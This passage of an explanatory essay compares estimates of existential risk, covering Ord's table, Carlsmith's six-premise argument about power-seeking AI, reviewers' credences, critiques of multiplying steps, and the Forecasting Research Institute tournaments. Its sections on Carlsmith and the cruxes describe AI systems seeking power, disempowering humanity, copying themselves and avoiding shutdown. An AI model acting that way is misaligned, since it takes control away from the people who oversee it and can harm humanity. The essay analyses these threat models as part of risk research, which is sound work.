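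A newspaper could report 2% and 19% as two experts' estimates of the risk, when both figures came from one person with the same beliefs about the world. In Stirling's terms, this is ambiguity, and more research on viruses or AI would not remove it.

Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly present Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, and the headline of Steven Stern's article makes the same mistake. They propose studying the probability of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. ÓhÉigeartaigh largely does this by asking only what could kill everyone and how likely it is. Some of Ord's threats then look much smaller. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly and finds no plausible way for environmental damage to do so. For engineered pandemics, he contrasts Ord's one in 30 with other researchers' view that the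 chance of extinction is "extremely low". Part of that gap may again arise because Ord's figure includes permanent collapse.

Estimating extinction separately removes most of the ambiguity, but not the uncertainty about AI and engineered viruses. An estimate of extinction alone also leaves out permanent tyranny, which people with very different values would want to prevent. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers could begin by describing dystopias that nearly every moral theory rejects. Estimators could then publish one figure for extinction and one for each such dystopia, and readers could add up the figures for the outcomes they consider catastrophic.

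### How researchers produce such numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox's *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) appeared in the same year as Ord's book and reviewed 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Ord's table was not among them. About 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

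Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods on how well they use evidence (rigour), how well they handle uncertainty, how easily small research groups can apply them (accessibility), and how useful the results are. The table shows five of these methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
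| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

Most of Ord's total comes from one person's opinion, a method that received the lowest rating for handling uncertainty. Beard and colleagues recommended wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. Such methods can reveal errors that one person would miss, but experts may move towards agreement just to avoid standing out.

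Researchers who have data and a model can also disagree. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues complained most about estimators who could easily have explained their reasoning and stated their uncertainty but did not. They thought these estimators mainly feared for their reputations, since admitting doubt may make a researcher seem less credible and showing each step makes mistakes easier to find. Ord did better than many by this standard, because he stated a margin of error and devoted much of a book to his reasons.

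### What the numbers are for

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its use, and Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses. To predict a risk, for example to set an insurance premium or weigh a policy's costs against its benefits, people need an accurate absolute probability. To set priorities, they may only need to know which risks are larger. To coordinate, groups need a figure that they can all accept for the time being or that draws attention to a problem, even if it is quite inaccurate.

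Ord's table is more useful for ranking risks than for predicting them, because no one can check whether 10% is closer to the truth than 1%. Steven Stern recommends reading it as a ranking. Ord allows for errors of a factor of three, which could not reverse the order of AI and asteroids, because his AI figure is 100,000 times his asteroid figure. But his figures for AI and engineered pandemics differ only by a factor of three, so either could be the larger. The ranking is still Ord's opinion, and Stern would put AI much lower.

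Steven Stern also suggests that one in six is about the right number to raise alarm, since the public might ignore one in 100 and dismiss one in three as raving. That would explain why the figure spread, but it isn't evidence that the figure is correct. An estimate that people accept for its effect can later be used in a cost-benefit calculation that needs an accurate one. Researchers sometimes adjust an estimate to suit its audience. Rowe and Beard report that Martin Hellman, an engineer who studied nuclear deterrence, deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war so that more people would take it seriously.

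Baum replied to Beard and colleagues that decisions often do not require a probability of catastrophe. For example, Ord favours cleaner indoor air as a defence against pandemics, and notes that it would also reduce colds and flu. If those benefits alone cover the cost, a government can act without deciding whether the chance of an engineered catastrophe is one in 30 or one in 30,000. The probability matters when a measure is expensive and would help only in a catastrophe, or when a government must choose which of two defences to fund.

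Baum also argued that better analysis generally takes more work. In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this trade-off but maintained that researchers could easily make their estimates both more rigorous and easier to produce. With little effort, an estimator could add a few sentences on what they counted as a catastrophe and what response they assumed, which would prevent several of the misunderstandings about Ord's table.

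Defenders of published figures argue that a table like Ord's lets critics object to particular lines. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, concentrated on AI and engineered pandemics, which make up about 70% of the total. Without the AI line, the remaining lines still imply a risk of about one in 11. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, compared his results with Ord's. He gave AI a similar relative importance but gave engineered biology about a third of the importance Ord gave it. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since Grilo estimated extinction and Ord estimated existential catastrophe.

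Ord's table also prompted one reader to compile a public spreadsheet of existential-risk estimates. It lists the estimator, event and period for each estimate, and converts the figures to a common timescale. Such collections make differences of definition easier to see. They can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a reader may count twenty similar figures as independent judgements when several of the estimators had read Ord first.

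## Joseph Carlsmith's six-step estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Ord's AI estimate had only two parts, so a reader who doubted his 20% chance of losing control had no smaller estimates to examine. A year after Ord's book, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided a similar claim into six premises and gave each a probability. Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

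*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) examines one kind of catastrophe, in which people build AI systems with goals they did not intend, and the systems seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

### The six premises

The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. They are called "capable agents" in the table.

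| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
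| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the product is the probability that all six are true:

P(1 to 6) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1,2) × … ≈ 5%

Carlsmith took the 65% from his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report. For the second premise, he expected planning to help with many of the tasks people want AI to do, though collections of narrow systems might do them instead. He found the third hard to judge. Developers select systems by their measured behaviour and do not directly control their goals, but training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but was pessimistic about cooperation among the many companies and governments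 involved. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale falls far short of the defeat of humanity. He wrote that he had not thought much about the sixth.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it.

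### The revision and later events

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no reasons there and no new figures for the premises. The closest he came to an explanation was telling a reviewer that he was thinking of raising premise 5, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be close to one where humanity loses power altogether. To get above 10% by changing only that premise, he would have had to double its probability to about 80%.

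Carlsmith's credences date from 2021, and events up to late 2026 bear most directly on his first two premises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", and AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Treating premise 1 as certain and leaving the other credences unchanged raises the estimate to 7.9%. Treating premise 2 as certain too raises it to 9.9%.

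But the other credences probably should not all stay the same. Carlsmith was hopeful about premise 3 partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress, so the early arrival of advanced AI is a reason to raise that credence. No AI system has done anything like $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, but this is only weak evidence against premise 4, which covers the period until 2070. Events so far provide little evidence about premises 5 and 6.

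### Finding the disagreement

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report and published a dozen of the reviews, most of which give a probability for each premise. The table shows six of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI, David Wallace and David Thorstad are philosophers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo are forecasters, and the software engineer is anonymous. The last row gives the May 2023 medians of a group of superforecasters whose reviews Open Philanthropy also funded.

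| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
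| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner differ tenfold in their totals but agree exactly on premises 2, 3 and 4. The other three premises account for the whole gap:

65/25 × 40/20 × 95/50 ≈ 10

Aschenbrenner expected capable agents to arrive later and thought people could correct their mistakes more easily. He also thought that AI systems in control might have values only slightly different from human ones, or better. The disagreement about timing concerns the pace of technology and will be resolved as time passes. The disagreement about values is mostly about what makes a future good, which is ambiguity in Stirling's sense. The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith on this point, putting premise 6 at 40%. He gave their figure less weight because he considered the question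 largely philosophical.

Wallace and the software engineer both reached a total of 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070. The engineer thought they would almost certainly arrive but that people would avoid large failures. If both treated premise 1 as certain and changed nothing else, Wallace's figure would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to about 2.5%, a difference that would not be visible from the totals alone.

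Others have also used the premises to organise evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's. But Carlsmith admitted that two people who give a premise different probabilities may have different events in mind, because he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market.

### How extra steps lower the total

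A person who thinks a claim is 50% likely and splits it into six equally likely steps must give each step about 89%, because 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5. Many people are reluctant to give probabilities that high. If they give each step 79% instead, the overall probability drops to 24%. With three steps, each needs only about 79%, and lowering each by the same ten points reduces the overall probability only to 33%.

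Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls this the multi-stage fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He points out that someone who is unsure about every step and assigns each a 50% probability gets about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares suspects that the number of steps strongly influenced the estimate.

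There is some evidence that splitting the argument into more steps lowers the estimate. Soares gave 77% on a three-step version of the argument and 69% on the six-step version. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%, although he may also have been counting other routes to catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their direct estimate. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the median of the forecasters' individual products need not equal the product of their medians.

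Carlsmith's figures don't show the effect. His three-step version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, slightly less than his six-step total. But he had grown used to the six premises and tried to keep the versions consistent, so this is a weak test.

Soares also showed that the choice of what to split can decide the answer. Suppose survival until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then:

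0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 22.5%

Credences as moderate as Carlsmith's therefore give a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith had restated his argument in terms of survival, but this could not correct the bias, because in his version humanity survives if *any* of six things goes right.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, nobody should estimate the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack without separating the parts. A list of steps is sound only if each step is necessary, and neither Carlsmith's list nor Soares's fully meets that condition. In Soares's example, humanity might survive with a careless research culture or only ten years to prepare if the technical problem turned out to be easy enough, and 22.5% would then be too low.

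### When premises are linked

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even when the premises are linked, as long as each credence takes full account of the earlier premises. Carlsmith acknowledged that this is hard. In the following made-up example, governments and companies turn out to be either careful or careless about AI, with equal probability.

| | Careful | Careless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
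| Premise 4 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Premise 5, if premise 4 is true | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both | 4% | 63% | 33.5% |

The averages in the first two rows match Carlsmith's credences, but multiplying them gives 26%, when the probability that both premises hold is 33.5%. If AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, the probability that people are the careless kind is 69%. The credence for premise 5 should then be 52%, which raises the overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.6%. Multiplying the averages is a milder form of the error in fault trees that treat pumps with a shared power cable as independent.

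In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) finds a similar problem in a model that treats humanity's defences as a series of layers. Grossi argues that even someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should give catastrophe a higher probability than might seem right at first, because of how the layers depend on one another.

A link can also work the other way, if damage provokes people to act. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, and thought governments might respond with research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds but thought the disaster itself unlikely, because an AI able to do that much harm would probably be able to kill everyone. He expected governments to fail to learn from smaller warnings, as he thought they were failing to learn from COVID-19. Carlsmith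 pointed to the strong public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They disagree about whether a large accident should raise or lower the credence in premise 5, and no AI accident on that scale has happened.

### Routes left off the list

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives the probability of catastrophe by one path and leaves out every other path. Carlsmith therefore called his estimate a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. In the omitted cases, for example, someone could release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity.

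Small chances of catastrophe on paths the estimate leaves out can add up. Carlsmith's credences imply a 31% chance (65% × 80% × 60%) that people can build capable agents and have strong incentives to do so, but that safe ones are not much harder to build. If people still caused a catastrophe by mistake in one in twenty of those futures, the total would rise by 1.6 percentage points, or nearly a third. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for all such paths together, and he told Soares he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk.

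Carlsmith left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that does what they want. Lifland put the six-premise path at 30% and existential catastrophe from AI by any path at 35% to 40%. Ord's table has a line for unforeseen risks, which have no obvious place in a list of necessary steps.

### Replacing single values with distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the economist Alex Bates thought that estimates like Carlsmith's were too high because they ignored how uncertain each step was. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed someone would build highly capable AI and dropped the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%, so splitting the question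 lowered the answer by about a fifth.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for challenges to its views on AI. However, Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays.

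The pattern comes from multiplying probabilities. A smaller example has two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%.

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Three of the four worlds have a risk below 10%, because one low factor is enough to make the product low. The median is 9%, and so is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four products multiplied together. But the ordinary mean is (1% + 9% + 9% + 81%) ÷ 4 = 25%, exactly what a person gets by multiplying the average for each step, 50% × 50%. For independent steps this always holds:

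mean of the product = product of the means

Uncertainty about the steps therefore does not lower the mean. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean, calculated from odds. Bates put the simple mean of the simulations at perhaps 15%, and one reader of the results put it at 9.65%. The 18.7% is higher than either because Bates averaged the survey answers as odds, not as probabilities. So the finding that half of the simulated worlds have a low risk is correct given the method, but it does not mean that someone with these beliefs should give catastrophe a 1.6% chance.

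Bates warned that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are correlated, and people's answers probably are. In the small example, the 10% answers might all come from an optimist and the 90% answers from a pessimist. Keeping each person's answers together gives two products, 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. Drawing each answer separately adds two products of 9%, which neither person believes, and lowers the mean to 25%. Bates found a similar pattern in the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, but those simulations also drew each answer separately.

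### When the spread matters

If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 20% risk, the mean risk is 10.05% and the geometric mean is 1.4%. If an insurer covered thousands of buildings, half with each level of risk, about 10% would burn down, and premiums based on 1.4% would ruin the company. Someone who must make a single decision now, with no chance to learn more, should likewise use the mean.

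The spread matters if people can find out which world they are in before they act. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard that prevents it would cause a loss of 5.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10.05 |
| Buy the safeguard now | 5 |
| Find out first, and buy only if the risk is 20% | 2.55 |

A study that reveals the true risk is worth up to 2.45 units here. The same study would be worth nothing if the risk were known to be 10.05%, even though the mean is the same. The spread also matters when people face the same danger repeatedly. If the figures are risks per decade, the chance of surviving ten decades is about 55% with the two possible worlds, compared with 35% with a constant risk of 10.05%. The chance is higher with two possible worlds because the longer people survive, the more likely they are to be in the safer world.

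This supports Bates's main recommendation that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. But the simulated worlds combine different people's opinions, and nobody knows whether a study could distinguish between them. If the low answers come from optimists and the high ones from pessimists, a study is useful only if its evidence would change their minds. Bates suggested starting with whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. On the step in which such an AI goes on to disempower humanity, self-described experts gave an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, the largest gap on any step.

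## The 2022 forecasting tournament on human extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI brought together people with opposing views on human extinction, who argued for months, and offered money to those who argued and forecast well. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers had worked alone, and the people who answered Bates's survey never had to defend their figures to one another.

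### Participants, definitions and rewards

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. The rest were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

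The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any fall in the population below 5,000. These definitions leave out the permanent tyrannies that Ord includes and most other forms of lost potential.

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. They also wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. FRI can check forecasts against what happens for questions that close by 2030, but it needed another incentive for the later ones. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good substitutes for it are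 hard to find. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and closer predictions received higher scores.

### The medians

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
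| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The experts were more pessimistic. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction.

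Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their probability of extinction by their probability of catastrophe suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, compared with under 2% of nuclear ones. The same calculation for the AI experts gives 25% for AI. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe (a factor of almost six) than about whether that catastrophe would end in extinction (a factor of 1.4). These ratios are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

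The superforecasters' figures for separate causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. The difference may be partly an allowance for unknown dangers, like the line for unforeseen risks in Ord's table, and partly an artefact, since the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. The tournament also left out pathogens, which FRI asked about in a separate survey afterwards because its funders worried that discussing them in the tournament might spread dangerous information.

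A parallel survey of the public gave reason to doubt any very small stated probability. Respondents who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One reader suggested that the examples of very rare events shown with the odds question had lowered the answers. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But the tournament did not test for this effect in its participants, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would be as large as many of the disagreements in the results.

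### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence as ideal Bayesians. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast soon. They support this explanation with two observations about the participants most worried about AI, who made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and who overestimated how worried everyone else was.

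There are also more ordinary explanations. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left many arguments with only one side. Former participants recalled that replies to their comments could take more than a week and that other people's notes were often hasty. One doubted that anyone changes their mind about a complex subject in a comment thread.

FRI tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI risk as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and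 the median concerned participant spent 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below one million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

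Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

### The search for cruxes

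Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. They illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the present one:

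0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they did not, the person would have a reason to change the estimate today. For similar reasons, it is hard to find a question that both sides expect to bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if such a question existed, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would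 sway them, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know how research on aligning AI with human goals would go. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether AI systems would visibly seek power. People often argue about AI's near-term economic effects and most measures of its ability, but these would change few estimates in either group. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions that might be informative (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

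### What kind of disagreement remains

Differing definitions can explain only a little of the gap, because both groups answered the same carefully worded question. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the groups differed by a factor of more than 150. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and added outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Choosing which harms and which centuries to ask about is a matter of ambiguity in Stirling's sense.

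The disagreement on the narrower question is mostly strict uncertainty. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

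The two groups also started from different comparisons. Sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Each side chose its own standard for which cases counted as similar, a difficulty Knight would have recognised. Until people build an advanced AI system, no one can use data to settle which set of cases it belongs with.

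In the 2022 tournament, participants who gave high estimates of extinction risk from AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, so their AI estimates may not have depended only on evidence about AI. They may also have reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is, or membership of a group that worries about all three risks. In the follow-up, one of the most informative cruxes was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people treat their peers' views as evidence, rather than that they want to conform.

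How much the gap matters depends on the decision. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. When FRI asked participants in the 2022 tournament how to spend an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was already spending money on such risks. A government deciding how much growth to give up for safety would still need to know whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 20%.

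### The questions that have closed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. The first three rows cover language models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

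| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Any one result alone favours the experts by a factor of only two to four, so the strength of the combined evidence is somewhere between that and 65. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts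 underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Someone who expected technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions but badly on these. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that recent trends continue, or even that nothing changes.

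FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100, so the results give no general reason to trust either group more about extinction. They are relevant to one part of the reasoning, which is when advanced AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or that AI had transformed the world just as profoundly.

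| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, with no assumption about its progress | 0.225% | 2% |
| If such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The rows do not match perfectly, because the second is not limited to extinction from AI. They suggest that a superforecaster who fully conceded the point about timing would raise their estimate more than fourfold, to a sixth of the experts' estimate. Someone who had been that wrong about AI progress might also reasonably put less trust in their other judgements about AI, but the closed questions cannot show how much less.

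### Scoring forecasts of rare events

FRI will score more questions in 2030, but for very unlikely events even a large number of results may not separate a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose two people forecast a long series of independent events, and one always says 0.1% while the other always says 1%. If the true chance is *p*, a forecast *q* has an expected Brier score, or squared error, of:

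p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, so it is the same for everyone. The second is the penalty for being wrong about the odds.

| True chance | Expected score for 0.1% | Expected score for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.001080 |
| 1% | 0.009981 | 0.009900 |

When the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the score by only 0.000081 per question on average. That is less than a hundredth of the score, and luck can easily hide it. The person who says 0.1% gains 0.000099 on the person who says 1% each time nothing happens, but loses 0.0179, about 180 times as much, each time an event happens. The person who says 0.1% is therefore ahead if events have happened on fewer than about one in 182 questions, and behind if they have happened on more.

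| Questions with answers | Chance that the wrong person leads, if the true chance is 1% | If the true chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 300 | 20% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 7% | less than 0.1% |

Telling these two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence therefore takes about a thousand independent questions, and so far only 38 of the tournament's questions, of all kinds, have been resolved. Even if all 38 had been about events with a 1% chance, there would have been a 68% chance that none happened. In 2018, Friedman and colleagues could measure the value of precision only because they had hundreds of thousands of forecasts on questions that soon closed.

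Extinction forecasts are harder still to score. If humanity survives to 2100, the median AI expert's forecast of 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0009, the median superforecaster's 0.38% will get about 0.00001, and a forecast of zero will get a perfect score. As long as anyone is alive to calculate the scores, the lowest forecast scores best, however large the risk was. Survival will also be very weak evidence about who was right, because superforecasters gave it a 99.6% chance and AI experts 97%, a ratio of 1.03 to one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that a forecaster can consistently overestimate rare risks with almost no penalty to their score.

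Reciprocal scoring lets the organisers score forecasters without waiting for the outcome, by comparing their predictions of other people's answers with the answers those people gave. In the tournament, the people who did best at this gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Hadshar and FRI say that this would be a reason to trust the lower figures if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also more accurate over the long range, which nobody has been able to check. They also suggest that superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another, as members of a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years. If most participants share a mistake, reciprocal scoring gives higher scores to people who also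 make it or who know that others do.

### AI forecasters and smaller harms

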